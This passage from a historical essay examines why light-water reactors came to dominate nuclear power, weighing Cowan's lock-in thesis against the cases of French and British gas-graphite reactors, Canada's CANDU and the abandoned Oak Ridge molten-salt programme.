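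American utilities ordered around fifty more reactors in 1966 and 1967, now mostly at their own risk. Cowan shows how little these buyers knew with a comparison from Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's history of the industry, *Light Water*. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 MW. The average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 MW, more than four and a half times as much. Manufacturers claimed that each larger generation would be far cheaper, and utilities believed them, but the claims turned out to be badly wrong.

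Buyers ordered reactors several times larger than any that had been finished, so learning from finished plants can't explain those orders. The buyers were acting on forecasts, which came largely from the sellers. For premise 1, this means an early lead can grow without any improvement in the product, so long as buyers take popularity as a sign of quality. It also means the lead was more fragile than it looked, because a run of bad news could have reversed it. Christopher Hinton, who led the industrial side of Britain's nuclear programme, reminded a United Nations conference in the 1950s that one exploding boiler had set back the steam engine by many years.

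### What the cost estimates showed

Cost estimates from the 1950s don't show that light water was much cheaper than its rivals, but they don't consistently show that it was more expensive either. If it had looked much cheaper from the start, its early lead would explain little of its success. Cowan reports three sets of estimates. American companies studied several designs for the Commission in 1951–53, and Theodore Stern summarized their results in 1954. J. A. Lane compared the estimates presented at and after the United Nations' 1955 conference in Geneva. Another comparison, Project Size-Up, estimated costs separately for Britain and the United States.

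| Estimate | Light water, mills per kWh | Rival designs, mills per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Industry studies, 1951–53 | 6.4 (boiling), 6.8 (pressurized) | 6.5 (fast breeder), 10.3 (sodium-graphite) |
| Lane | 14.7 | 4.7 (gas-graphite) |
| Project Size-Up, Britain | 13.1 | 8.0 (gas-graphite) |
| Project Size-Up, United States | 19.6 | 17.9 (gas-graphite) |

In the industry studies, the boiling water reactor was the cheapest, but by a margin too small to be meaningful. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 mills "may not be out of the margin of uncertainty". By that standard, Project Size-Up's American figures, which differ by less than a tenth, are too close to rank the reactors. The gap in its British figures is proportionally about as large as the one Stern described, so it may also fall within the margin of uncertainty. Cheaper capital probably contributed to the British result,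 since gas-graphite plants are bulky and expensive to build but cheap to fuel.

Only Lane's figures, which put light water at three times the cost of gas-graphite, look decisive. But Cowan points out that they are biased, because the estimates for water reactors assumed fairly small plants, and engineers at the time expected the cost per kilowatt-hour to fall steeply with size. Some of the difference therefore reflects the size of the plants people had chosen to design, and we can't tell how much.

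These estimates rule out the explanation that decision-makers chose light water because their calculations clearly favoured it, but they can't show that gas-graphite would have been cheaper in the long run. Nobody in the 1950s had built a large commercial plant of either kind, and light water's later costs differed so much from the forecasts that there is little reason to trust the forecasts for its rivals.

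### Whether experience made reactors cheaper

Cowan's explanation depends on reactors improving with use, and he cites three statistical studies from the 1970s and 1980s. W. E. Mooz, at the RAND Corporation, found that construction cost less when the firm in charge had built more plants, after allowing for other influences. This only partly supports increasing returns, because some of what a construction firm learns, such as how to schedule the work or deal with regulators, would help it build any kind of reactor. Only the lessons specific to light-water reactors put rival designs at a disadvantage.

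Martin Zimmerman estimated that the first two completed plants together cut later costs by only about 15 per cent, which suggests that the light-water reactor's lead was modest. If a rival could learn as fast, two subsidized plants would close most of that gap, although somebody would still have to pay for its prototypes and fuel factories. Paul Joskow and George Rozanski found that plants ran more reliably as experience grew. That would also have attracted later buyers, provided that what crews learned carried over to other plants and wasn't specific to their own reactor.

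Later evidence gives much less support to the idea that practice made reactors cheap. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that later American plants of a standard design cost more than the first. It traced over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to soft costs such as supervising labour. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Arnulf Grubler, 2010) found that construction costs also rose in France, where a single state-owned utility built light-water reactors in long series.

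Builders may have saved money through experience even though costs rose, because plants also grew larger and more complex and regulators asked for more, which could have hidden the savings. But the rising costs make it hard to argue that utilities kept buying light-water reactors because each one made the next cheaper. If there was lock-in, it must have depended on other things that come with use, such as trained operators, licensing rules written around water, and suppliers with factories to keep busy. Developers of a new reactor type would have had to create all of these while also paying the higher wages and meeting the stricter rules that made light water more expensive, so light water could keep its lead even as its costs rose.

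### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan concedes that he can't prove light water inferior. He calls a technology superior if it would have yielded the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive, which is almost impossible to prove because the alternative industries were never built. The best available substitute is to compare operating records, and Cowan found that heavy-water reactors had outperformed light-water ones up to 1987. If each country counts once, instead of each reactor, light water does much better, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but still comes second. Although the figures aren't adjusted for differences in regulation, and Canada ran most of the heavy-water plants, they do show that a less popular design could be at least as reliable.

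Rickover, on the other side, rejected sodium as costly and unreliable, and Gillespie and colleagues also favour light water on cost and reliability in their history. Both judgements partly reflect light water's head start. The Commission was comparing a design with years of naval engineering behind it to designs with much less. Rickover was also choosing for submarines, where a reactor has to fit inside a hull and keep working far from a repair yard. A power station has more room. A small core is still useful on land because it needs a smaller vessel and less concrete, but that would not have decided the choice by itself.

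Cowan's thesis is therefore much more convincing for gas and heavy water than for sodium. Sodium was used in a working submarine, and the problems there, leaks between sodium and water and long repairs, would also matter in a power station. Light water's early advantage over sodium thus rests at least partly on merit. The Navy dropped gas mainly because of size and weight, without a working prototype, and some 1950s estimates put gas well ahead on cost. Canada kept heavy water, while France and Britain eventually turned to light water.

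Even if Cowan is right about gas, he has shown only that a cheaper or more efficient design may have lost, not that a safer one did. Premise 2 therefore needs separate evidence. Accident risk to the public played almost no part in the decisions recounted here. The one hazard that clearly influenced the outcome, the reaction of sodium with water, counted against the sodium-cooled rival.

Light-water reactors have kept their lead long after the Navy's original choice. In the mid-2020s they made up more than four-fifths of the world's operating power reactors and about nine in ten of those under construction.

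## Why France and Britain dropped gas-graphite reactors and Canada kept heavy water

In 1968 British nuclear stations generated 28 billion kilowatt-hours, twice as much as American ones, according to a late-1969 report to the French Senate. Nearly all of it came from gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators. France was building its own version, and gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in those first years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Canada, with a heavy-water design, generated only 1 billion kilowatt-hours that year. An early lead was not enough to keep a design in use, since Britain and France gave up their gas-graphite reactors while Canada kept its heavy-water ones.

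### Natural uranium in France

The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) had little choice at first because the United States kept uranium enrichment secret and heavy water was expensive. It settled on natural uranium metal, graphite and carbon dioxide gas, and parliament approved the design in 1952. Hervé Bercegol adds in *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* that these reactors also made plutonium, which the CEA wanted for weapons and future breeder reactors.

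Natural uranium leaves few neutrons to spare. According to a 1970 report to the Sénat, the chain reaction fails if more than about 1.5 neutrons per fission are lost. Engineers therefore clad the fuel in a light, fragile magnesium alloy. The metal fuel limited the gas to about 410°C, so only 30 per cent of the heat became electricity. The core also had to be very large. The first reactor at Saint-Laurent had 3,000 fuel channels, a huge loading machine and a complex system to detect broken cladding.

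| Plant | Type | Output | First power | Early record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinon 1 | Gas-graphite | 70 MW | 1963 | Unavailable for 66% of its first five years |
| Chinon 2 | Gas-graphite | 200 MW | 1965 | Unavailable for 56% of its first two years, but available for 89% of 1969 |
| Chinon 3 | Gas-graphite | 480 MW | 1966 | Unavailable for 76% of its first two years |
| Saint-Laurent 1 | Gas-graphite | 480 MW | 1969 | Ran well for about six months, then some fuel melted |
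| Chooz | PWR | 242 MW | 1967 | Stopped from February 1968 to May 1970 |

This poor record doesn't show that light water was more reliable, because light-water plants broke down too. Chooz, a Franco-Belgian plant of Westinghouse design, failed when turbulent water damaged the inside of the reactor, and a similar plant in Italy had stopped the year before. The 1970 report still found gas-graphite at a serious disadvantage, because the reactors were so large and complex that even small faults took a long time to repair. In October 1969, an error in handling the loading computer put a piece of graphite into Saint-Laurent 1 in place of a fuel element. About 50 kilograms of uranium melted, and the repairs took until the following September.

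### The decision of November 1969

Électricité de France (EDF), the nationalized utility, had built its own gas-graphite reactors alongside the CEA's. The historian Gabrielle Hecht argues in *Political Designs* that each institution's reactor embodied a different vision of the French state. In 1965 both institutions still agreed, at least officially, that France should not rule out proven foreign designs that used enriched uranium, according to EDF's annual report for that year. But the CEA also hoped that a new ring-shaped fuel would rescue gas-graphite. By the end of the decade the choice of reactor had become a long struggle, which Bercegol describes as taking place within each institution as well as between them.

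Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959, wanted France to depend on nobody for its energy or its weapons, which favoured natural uranium. The policy began to shift while he was in office. In December 1967 his government decided to continue with gas-graphite and also gain experience with light water, and in January 1969 a Franco-Belgian company ordered a large PWR for Tihange, in Belgium. De Gaulle resigned in April 1969, and his successor, Georges Pompidou, chaired the council that decided to change the policy on 13 November 1969. De Gaulle's departure may have made the change easier. Cowan connects it with his death, but he died in November 1970, a year after the council's decision.

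The official announcement tactfully promised further research on natural uranium and described the new enriched-uranium stations as "diversification". Two men who had supported the change disagreed about who had pushed for it. Philippe Boulin (2000), the former head of the reactor builder Framatome, said in *L'aventure nucléaire en France* that the decision followed a proposal from EDF. Marcel Boiteux, who had run EDF, replied that the government had taken full responsibility for it.

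The cost estimates favoured light water, though not by a reliable margin. The 1969 Sénat report put electricity from Saint-Laurent at about 3.8 centimes per kilowatt-hour and from Tihange at 2.8. It warned that the figures weren't strictly comparable, since Tihange was larger, would borrow on different terms and had not been built. Most witnesses who spoke to the senators in 1970 thought gas-graphite cost about 10 per cent more to run, and the usual estimate was that light water cost 10 to 20 per cent less to build. Bercegol notes that the economic case has since been questioned, but he cites only Cowan, so this isn't independent support for Cowan's view.

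Oil was a stronger competitor than either reactor. The planners had based the cost target for gas-graphite on the price of oil, which then fell by a quarter, and by then a conventional station produced electricity for about 3 centimes. If oil had become expensive five years earlier, France might have ordered a series of gas-graphite plants before it had a licensed alternative ready.

Export hopes had also faded. The energy commission for the national plan of 1966–70 had been pleased that France was now the only country building gas-graphite reactors, and sorry that Canada was a serious competitor in heavy water. If returns increase with adoption, the commission was wrong to be pleased, because no other country would help pay for learning. By 1970 the Sénat's investigators thought a French market of 1,000 MW a year was too small to produce competitive reactors of any kind, when American manufacturers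 expected more than 10,000 MW a year. They advised France to build American designs under licence, without changes, and to save its own design work for breeders.

This is good evidence of lock-in, since the size of the American industry was a reason to join it. But the senators also thought gas-graphite was a clumsy technology with inherent handicaps. Neither explanation involves safety. The senators compared reactor types on technical, economic and political grounds, and dealt with accidents in a footnote that called them highly improbable in peacetime.

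For the first all-French PWR station, at Fessenheim, Framatome bid 242 million francs, while a rival offering boiling water reactors asked for 360 million. Boulin recalled that four managers each wrote down a figure and took the average. They had decided to charge for a mass-produced reactor rather than a prototype, much as General Electric had done at Oyster Creek. Boulin also traced the preference for pressurized over boiling water to French experience with submarine reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, EDF ordered PWRs in bulk, and by 2000 it was running 58 of them.

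### Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor

Britain's first power reactors, called Magnox after the magnesium alloy around their fuel, resembled the French ones. Calder Hall, the first, opened in 1956 and made plutonium as well as electricity. Britain built 26 Magnox reactors but exported only two, one to Italy and one to Japan.

Their successor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), used enriched uranium oxide in steel cladding. That let the gas reach about 650°C, raised efficiency to about 40 per cent and cut the number of fuel channels to about 400. Britain had its own enrichment plant, so it could make this change without depending on the Americans. In 1965 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state utility for England and Wales, chose the AGR over an American boiling water reactor for its Dungeness B station. Its appraisal found the AGR slightly cheaper, partly because operators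 were supposed to be able to refuel it without shutting it down.

The only AGR in operation was a prototype at Windscale that produced about 32 MW. Each reactor at Dungeness B was to produce 600 MW, nearly nineteen times as much. The builders began with an incomplete design, and the consortium in charge collapsed in 1969. The station was due to open in 1970 but first supplied electricity in 1983. Meanwhile, Britain had ordered four more AGR stations. Three consortia built the five stations to three different designs, so Britain gave up most of the benefit of repeating one design, even though it had a single dominant customer.

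By 1973 the Generating Board wanted American PWRs. In 1974 the government instead chose the steam-generating heavy water reactor, a British design with a 100 MW prototype at Winfrith in Dorset. It used heavy water as the moderator and let ordinary water boil in separate pressure tubes. Redesigning it for commercial size raised the cost, growth in electricity demand slowed, and in 1978 the government cancelled the programme before construction began on any station. It ordered two more AGR stations and kept the PWR as an option. Margaret Thatcher's government announced a series of PWRs in 1979, but Britain completed only one, Sizewell B, which began generating in 1995 after a public inquiry that sat for 340 days.

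### Cracks in the pressure vessel

Britain hesitated over the PWR partly because of its pressure vessel, a steel container with walls about 20 centimetres thick that holds the core and its water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Emergency cooling systems can replace water lost through a broken pipe, but they can't keep the core covered if the vessel itself bursts.

A crack in steel under tension can grow slowly for years and then, at a critical size, run through the metal almost instantly. In the simplest case, a crack that runs through a wide plate, the load on the crack's tip is *K* = *σ*√(π*a*), where *σ* is the stress pulling the crack open and *a* is half the crack's length. The steel breaks when *K* reaches a limit called its fracture toughness. Because of the square root, halving the toughness cuts the critical crack length to a quarter. Neutrons from the core gradually reduce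 the toughness of the steel. In an accident, cold emergency water can chill the hot inner wall, which adds stress and makes the metal more brittle.

Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist and former government chief scientific adviser, raised this danger publicly in 1974. He doubted that manufacturers and inspectors could reliably keep dangerous cracks out of such a thick vessel. A study group under Walter Marshall of the UK Atomic Energy Authority reported in 1976 and 1982 that the risk was acceptably low if the steel, welding and inspection all met strict standards. In international trials on steel blocks with known defects, the standard ultrasonic inspection of the time missed many large flaws, but better methods found such flaws in later trials. Sizewell B's vessel used large forged rings to reduce the number of welds, and independent teams inspected it repeatedly. Cottrell eventually accepted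 the design on these conditions.

No commercial PWR vessel has burst, and the French experience suggests that the danger was manageable but expensive. When cracks appeared in welds on Fessenheim's vessel, Boulin's engineers calculated that the cracks would take about 40 years to grow through. Boiteux recalled that a four-millimetre crack had still forced the plants concerned to stop for a year, at a cost of several hundred million francs.

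The rival designs do better on this hazard. An AGR's vessel is made of concrete held in compression by thousands of steel cables, which inspectors can check and replace, and the gas doesn't escape if one cable fails. A pressure-tube reactor has no large high-pressure vessel at all. The vessel debate helped the heavy-water design, which had a real safety advantage, win government backing in 1974. The design failed because it was expensive and unready, which supports premise 3 only if earlier development would have fixed both problems.

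### The later record of the British gas-cooled fleet

Britain built 14 AGRs at seven stations, and none has had a core meltdown. Dungeness B performed badly throughout, last generated in 2018 and closed in 2021. Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B first produced power in 1976 and ran until 2022. The last two stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, improved on the Hinkley Point design and opened in 1988 with far less trouble, so the AGR could work well once its builders repeated a design.

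The programme is now ending because the reactors are ageing. Radiation gradually cracks the graphite bricks in the core, which cannot be replaced. Four stations with eight reactors, all owned by EDF, were still scheduled to operate in 2026. Hartlepool and Heysham 1 are due to close in March 2028, and Heysham 2 and Torness in March 2030. Britain has chosen PWRs for both large stations it is now building.

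### Canada's slower route

Canada began with heavy water because it had worked on heavy-water reactors during the war. It had neither an enrichment plant nor the heavy industry to forge large pressure vessels. Its reactor, the CANDU, does not need either. A large horizontal tank holds the heavy-water moderator, which is kept cool and near atmospheric pressure. Several hundred zirconium-alloy tubes, each about 10 centimetres across, run the length of the tank. They contain the fuel and a separate supply of hot, pressurized heavy water, which carries the heat away.

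Natural uranium fuel needs frequent replacement, so CANDU operators refuel while the reactor runs at full power. Two machines lock on to opposite ends of one tube. One pushes in fresh fuel bundles, each about half a metre long, and the other collects the spent ones. Operators can also remove a damaged bundle as soon as they find it. But if the coolant boils away, the moderator remains and the reactivity rises, so designers gave later CANDUs two independent systems for rapid shutdown. The tubes also age. One ruptured at the Pickering station in 1983, and the owner had to replace the tubes in all four of the older reactors there.

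Canada could take its time because Ontario had hydroelectric power and access to cheap coal, and its timetable didn't depend on a weapons programme. A 20 MW demonstration reactor started in 1962, a 200 MW prototype followed in 1967, and four Pickering reactors of about 500 MW each came into service between 1971 and 1973. Ontario's public utility committed itself to Pickering before the prototype had run, so the programme was less cautious than this sequence implies. But the increase in reactor size was much smaller than Britain's, and the utility then kept ordering reactors from the same family.

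Comparing the three countries weakens any explanation based on American lock-in alone. All three had small home markets and faced the same American competition, but only Canada kept its design. Britain and France changed their designs from station to station and scaled them up quickly, while Canada stuck to one design and had a loyal buyer. Canada's reactor may also have been better, because heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite. According to the 1970 Sénat report, heavy-water reactors extracted about twice as much energy from each tonne of natural uranium as gas-graphite ones. With only three countries to compare, we can't tell how much the outcome depended on the quality of the design and how much on the way it was managed.

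Lock-in better explains why Canada sold only about a dozen power reactors abroad, to six countries. Most foreign utilities already had access to light-water suppliers and enriched fuel, and a CANDU needed an expensive stock of heavy water before it could start. Refuelling a CANDU while it is running also makes it easier to remove plutonium suitable for weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and Canada responded with stricter export conditions that put off some buyers. India later built its own series of reactors based on the CANDU.

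All the power reactors now operating in Canada are CANDUs. But Ontario completed its last one in 1993, and the new reactor it approved at Darlington in 2025 is a small boiling water reactor of American-Japanese design. Three decades without a new order had greatly reduced the CANDU's advantage, even in Canada.

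## The molten-salt reactor and the choice of the sodium breeder

Gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors lost ground in the market, but the molten-salt reactor never reached it. Its supporters often present it as the clearest case of a safer design thrown away. Energy from Thorium, an advocate's blog, argues that the United States set it aside for reasons that had "nothing to do with whether it would work". If so, the case would strongly support premise 3. The claim is partly right, but the sodium breeder, not the light-water reactor, took the molten-salt programme's place.

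### Fuel dissolved in salt

Engineers at Oak Ridge designed a reactor in which the coolant carries the fuel, whereas in most reactors the fuel stays still and the coolant flows past it. They dissolved uranium fluoride in a mixture of lithium and beryllium fluorides. With thorium fluoride added, the mixture melts at about 500°C and is 3.3 times as dense as water. Pumps push this fuel salt through channels in a block of graphite. The graphite is the moderator, so the chain reaction happens only while the salt is inside it. The salt leaves the core at about 700°C and heats a second, fuel-free salt, which boils water. Some other designs use molten salt only to cool solid fuel, which is a much smaller departure from normal practice, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Molten Salt Reactors*.

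Oak Ridge wanted its reactor to be a breeder. When thorium-232 captures a neutron, it becomes thorium-233, which decays within minutes to protactinium-233. The protactinium, with a half-life of 27 days, then decays to uranium-233, a good reactor fuel. The planned reactor would have made only 1.06 fissile atoms for each one it consumed, a thin margin. Protactinium that absorbs another neutron is lost as fuel, and fission products also absorb neutrons. To limit these losses, a chemical plant beside the reactor would have had to clean the salt continuously, processing all of it every ten days.

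### From low pressure to the drain tank

Morgan (2026), in *The Forgotten Fuel That Could Power Shipping's Future*, gives a typical popular version of the safety argument. In this account, the reactor works at atmospheric pressure, and if it overheats, the salt expands and slows the reaction. In an emergency, a plug of frozen salt melts and the fuel drains into a tank without operator action. The best check on these claims is the US Atomic Energy Commission's *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor* (1972), usually called WASH-1222.

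The claim about pressure is well supported. The vessel in the 1,000 MW Oak Ridge design needed to withstand only about five atmospheres, compared with roughly 150 in a PWR, and the salt would have stayed more than 550 degrees below its boiling point. A broken pipe would spill salt instead of releasing a burst of steam. The salt doesn't react quickly with air or water, and it holds iodine and strontium in stable compounds. But xenon and other gases escape from it, so the system that collects them must also stay sealed.

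By the Commission's figures, the fuel salt weighs about 3.28 grams per cubic centimetre near 700°C and gets lighter by 0.067 grams for every 100 degrees of warming. Heating it by 100 degrees therefore pushes roughly 2 per cent of the fuel out of the core, which lowers reactivity. Fission heats the salt directly, so this negative feedback is almost immediate, though it does not stop decay heat.

Draining the fuel from a molten-salt reactor moves the decay heat to a separate tank. Engineers keep a short length of the drain pipe cold enough to freeze the salt inside. If that cooling stops, the plug thaws and gravity empties the reactor into the tank, where the chain reaction can't continue because there is no graphite. The salt still produces heat, so the Commission wanted the tank to have a cooling system that could remove about 18 MW if the salt drained straight after operation. The design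 data allow for a brief peak of 53 MW. For comparison, Unit 1 at Fukushima was producing about 22 MW of decay heat when the tsunami arrived.

Morgan is right that draining stops the reaction without an operator, but the fuel still needs cooling. A tank is a better place to cool it than a damaged core, and the Oak Ridge design gave the tank 1,500 cooling tubes in 40 separate circuits. The reactor might get through a long blackout if those circuits could run by natural circulation, but if they needed pumps, it would have the same weakness as Fukushima. Some fission products would also stay on the metal of the heat exchangers and might need separate cooling, and the protactinium in the chemical plant would need cooling too.

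A molten-salt reactor can't melt down because its fuel is already liquid, but its fission products spread through the pumps, pipes and chemical plant, whereas solid fuel keeps most of them inside its cladding. The Commission concluded that nobody could yet say whether the design was safer than other reactors. MacPherson, who had directed the Oak Ridge programme until 1960, was more confident. In *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985), he wrote that he thought catastrophic accidents extremely unlikely because there was so little pressure to drive the radioactivity out.

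### The experiment at Oak Ridge

The molten-salt reactor came from an attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, for which a small one ran for nine days in 1954. By 1956 interest in the aircraft was fading, and Weinberg, the early advocate of pressurized water, was director of Oak Ridge. That year he hired MacPherson to adapt the technology for power stations. In 1959 a Commission task force compared three reactors with liquid fuel and judged molten salt the most likely to prove feasible. The Commission gave up the other two, including the water-based homogeneous reactor, which it had earlier ranked first for long-term competitiveness.

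The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment first sustained a chain reaction in June 1965. It generated no electricity and released its heat to the air through a radiator. The designers aimed for 10 MW but miscalculated the heat transfer, so the reactor reached only 8 MW. It ran on uranium-235 until March 1968. Chemists then removed the uranium from the salt in four days, and in October the experiment restarted as the first reactor to run on uranium-233 alone. By its final shutdown in December 1969, it had produced the energy equivalent of 13,172 hours at full power.

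People disagree about how well the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment ran. The Commission reported that it had met all its objectives, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Time Warp* adds that the graphite showed little or no damage. Ramana (2022), in *Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s*, counts 225 shutdowns, only 58 of them planned, and says the reactor operated about 40 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for American commercial plants. The comparison is harsh, because this was a first experiment and changing its fuel took half a year. It also counts only 13,172 hours of operation, although the reactor sustained a chain reaction for 17,655 hours, some of them at lower power.

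The causes of the shutdowns matter more than their number. Lightning storms, which have nothing to do with molten salt, caused five of the eleven important electrical failures. But pipes in the radioactive gas system clogged repeatedly, and fuel sometimes drained through the freeze valve unintentionally. A larger reactor would also need this equipment for safety.

The experiment left a great deal untested. The Commission compared it with the breeder that Oak Ridge hoped to build:

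| | Experiment | Planned breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output | 8 MW | 2,250 MW |
| Electrical output | None | 1,000 MW |
| Lifetime | 4 years | 30 years |
| Heat per litre of core | 2.7 kW | 22 kW |
| Thorium in the fuel | None | 12% of the salt's molecules |
| Fuel cleaning | In batches, with the reactor off | Continuous |
| Steam generators | None | 16 |

The experiment could not show that a molten-salt reactor would breed fuel or that its metal would last for decades at high power. It also provided little evidence about repairs, because its staff never had to replace a large radioactive component. The planned breeder would have produced about 280 times as much heat as the experiment, although the Commission assumed that developers would build plants of intermediate size first.

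### How the programme ended

In 1962 the Commission told President Kennedy that the country needed breeders to stretch its uranium. Its report described both the molten-salt breeder and the sodium-cooled fast breeder, which turns uranium-238 into plutonium. MacPherson noticed that the report gave about 60 per cent as much space to favourable discussion of molten salt as of sodium, which was surprisingly generous for a programme based at one laboratory. Sodium's supporters at once proposed a large national programme. The Oak Ridge group thought it more prudent to wait until their experiment had run. By then the sodium programme needed so much money that nobody in charge wanted to fund a competitor.

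Milton Shaw, who became head of the Commission's reactor development division in 1964, had worked for Rickover and led the team at Shippingport. Rofer (2015) argues in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* that Shaw brought naval habits with him. Starting in about 1968, he concentrated his division's resources on the sodium breeder, apparently without seriously consulting the laboratories' senior staff. Rofer saw the effects as a young employee at Los Alamos, where the reactor division suddenly closed, but she did not witness the decision, and she writes that a full explanation would require work in the Commission's archives. She overstates the effects when she claims that all other projects ended, because the molten-salt project kept a small budget for several more years.

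Shaw also cut research on light-water safety. Rofer thinks this research might have led to changes that prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. That is possible but speculative, particularly for Fukushima, given the flood there.

Weinberg objected to the cuts and lost his job at about the same time as the molten-salt programme lost its funding. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg's warnings about light-water reactors seem to have contributed more to his removal than his support for molten salt, though people sometimes describe it as a punishment for that support.

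In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years to develop molten-salt technology and build a demonstration reactor. Shaw's division completed WASH-1222 that September. On 29 January 1973 the Commission's budget proposal eliminated the programme, which cost $5 million a year. Krause (1973) reported in *Molten Salt*, an article for an Oak Ridge newspaper, that about 100 people worked directly on the programme. The Commission had just chosen Oak Ridge for its large sodium demonstration plant.

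The government restored the programme a year later, for reasons that MacPherson said he didn't understand. Oak Ridge then submitted a plan costing about $720 million, which the government also rejected. In 1976 it told the laboratory to stop for good, citing the budget.

### Politics and engineering

Weinberg thought the molten-salt reactor lacked support because it was unfamiliar. He wrote to the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, that the idea had "too chemical a flavor to be fully appreciated by non-chemists". MacPherson argued that only Oak Ridge really understood molten salt, while the sodium breeder program had started early and was spending government money in many parts of the country. Ramana replies that these explanations ignore the engineering, and that the operating record alone should have made people sceptical of the design.

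The engineering problems were real, and three stood out.

The reactor's nickel alloy, Hastelloy-N, had two faults. Neutrons turned impurities in the alloy into helium, which made the metal brittle. Tellurium, a fission product, attacked the surfaces in contact with the fuel salt. When engineers stretched samples after the experiment, cracks opened to a depth of about 0.2 millimetres. Such shallow cracks had not harmed the small reactor, but a breeder would expose its metal to far more fission products for far longer.

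Neutrons striking lithium in the salt produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The planned breeder would have made about 2,400 curies of it a day, compared with 40 to 50 in a light-water reactor. Heavy-water reactors of similar size make 3,500 to 5,800, and Canada was already running them, so the quantity alone didn't rule the design out. But tritium passes easily through hot metal, so it could reach the steam system and then the environment.

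The chemical plant was the least developed part. Oak Ridge had demonstrated the basic chemistry only in the laboratory. The process used liquid bismuth, which attacks most structural metals. The materials that could hold it, molybdenum and graphite, were hard to shape and join.

MacPherson objected that the Commission wrote its evaluation before Oak Ridge had solved the tritium and cracking problems. The laboratory later found that the second salt could capture tritium, and that keeping about 2 per cent of the uranium in a different chemical form controlled the attack by tellurium. Krause reported in February 1973 that adding titanium to the alloy would cure both of its faults, but this was premature, since *Program Plan for Development of Molten-Salt Breeder Reactors* (McNeese, 1974) still listed the choice of alloy composition and basic studies of tellurium among the work to be done.

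The 1958 textbook *Fluid Fuel Reactors* had already named containment, reliable components and remote repair as problems for every reactor with liquid fuel, so Shaw's division did not invent these concerns to help the sodium breeder.

Still, unsolved problems don't explain why the government stopped paying for research into them. WASH-1222 did not explicitly recommend cancellation, and it said that solving the problems would take continued support. By 1975 the sodium programme was spending about $400 million a year, 80 times the molten-salt budget. That smaller budget looks like good value for keeping a second option open when nobody knew which would work. Trying to build the reactor would have cost much more, possibly $2 billion by the Commission's estimate. The engineering problems made this next step expensive, and for political reasons nobody in Washington wanted to pay for it.

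The Commission also listed reasons why industry had stayed away, several of which are forms of increasing returns. Manufacturers and utilities had already committed to light-water, gas-cooled and sodium reactors, and nearly all their experience was with solid fuel. Fuel suppliers had little to gain from a reactor that needed no manufactured fuel elements. Two industrial groups did study the molten-salt breeder at their own expense, and in 1971 one of them concluded that the technology justified a demonstration plant, although it couldn't predict the plant's performance with confidence. According to Krause, the companies said they couldn't afford to build one without the government.

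### Losing to another unproven reactor

The molten-salt breeder lost its public funding to the sodium breeder, which was also unproven. Sodium reactors had a longer record, but it included partial meltdowns at an experimental breeder in Idaho in 1955 and at the Fermi plant near Detroit in 1966. Light-water reactors won the commercial market, but no utility ever had the chance to compare them with a molten-salt plant. Popular accounts tend to conflate these two contests. Superinteressante's *Cientistas chineses avançam em energia nuclear usando pesquisa abandonada pelos EUA*, for example, says that the United States dropped thorium reactors to focus on uranium ones, which readers would naturally take to mean the reactors in use today.

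The sodium breeder then failed to reach the American market too. A demonstration plant was planned for the Clinch River in Oak Ridge, but President Carter tried to cancel it. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) described a stalemate between Carter and Congress that had lasted since 1977. Carter's reasons included the spread of nuclear weapons, a reduced need for breeders, and the project's obsolescence and cost. Congress ended the project's funding in 1983, and the plant was never completed.

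This makes the case weaker evidence for premise 1 than it first appears. The sodium breeder had no customers whose use could have improved it. Its lead came from early government spending and the people and places that depended on that spending. The case supports the part of premise 3 about neglect, because molten salt lost before anyone had tested it at a useful size. But the government was choosing a way to save uranium, and safety had little to do with the decision.

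Better funding might not have saved the molten-salt reactor. Prospectors found more uranium, and electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had expected, which weakened the case for any breeder. In 1975 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment listed arguments for and against continuing with molten salt. One argument against, which Ramana calls prescient, was that the chances of needing the reactor were small, and this was also true of the sodium breeder.

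By 1985 MacPherson wanted a simpler molten-salt reactor that didn't breed. An Oak Ridge study had shown that one could run for 30 years without a chemical plant, with uranium added as needed and only the gases that came off by themselves removed. A 1970 estimate had put the construction cost of a molten-salt reactor within 1 per cent of a light-water one, although he admitted that only building one could confirm it. The simpler version might have competed with light-water reactors. But the programme's funding had depended on breeding since 1960, so Oak Ridge spent much of its effort on breeding, which was the hardest feature to build and turned out not to be needed.

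### The fuel left behind

After the experiment closed, Oak Ridge stored the fuel salt in its drain tanks and let it freeze. One attraction of fluoride salts had been that radiation doesn't break them down when they are hot and liquid. In the cold solid, however, radiation slowly released fluorine, which turned some of the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas. In the 1990s researchers discovered that uranium had migrated to other parts of the facility, where it might have started an accidental chain reaction.

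Ramana puts the cost of dealing with the reactor's remains at hundreds of millions of dollars, dozens of times what the reactor cost to build. Oak Ridge could probably have avoided much of this cost by removing the uranium promptly, as it did with the first batch in 1968. A comparison with light-water reactors still has to include the stored salt, because their solid fuel doesn't turn to gas in storage.

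### Molten salt in China and the United States

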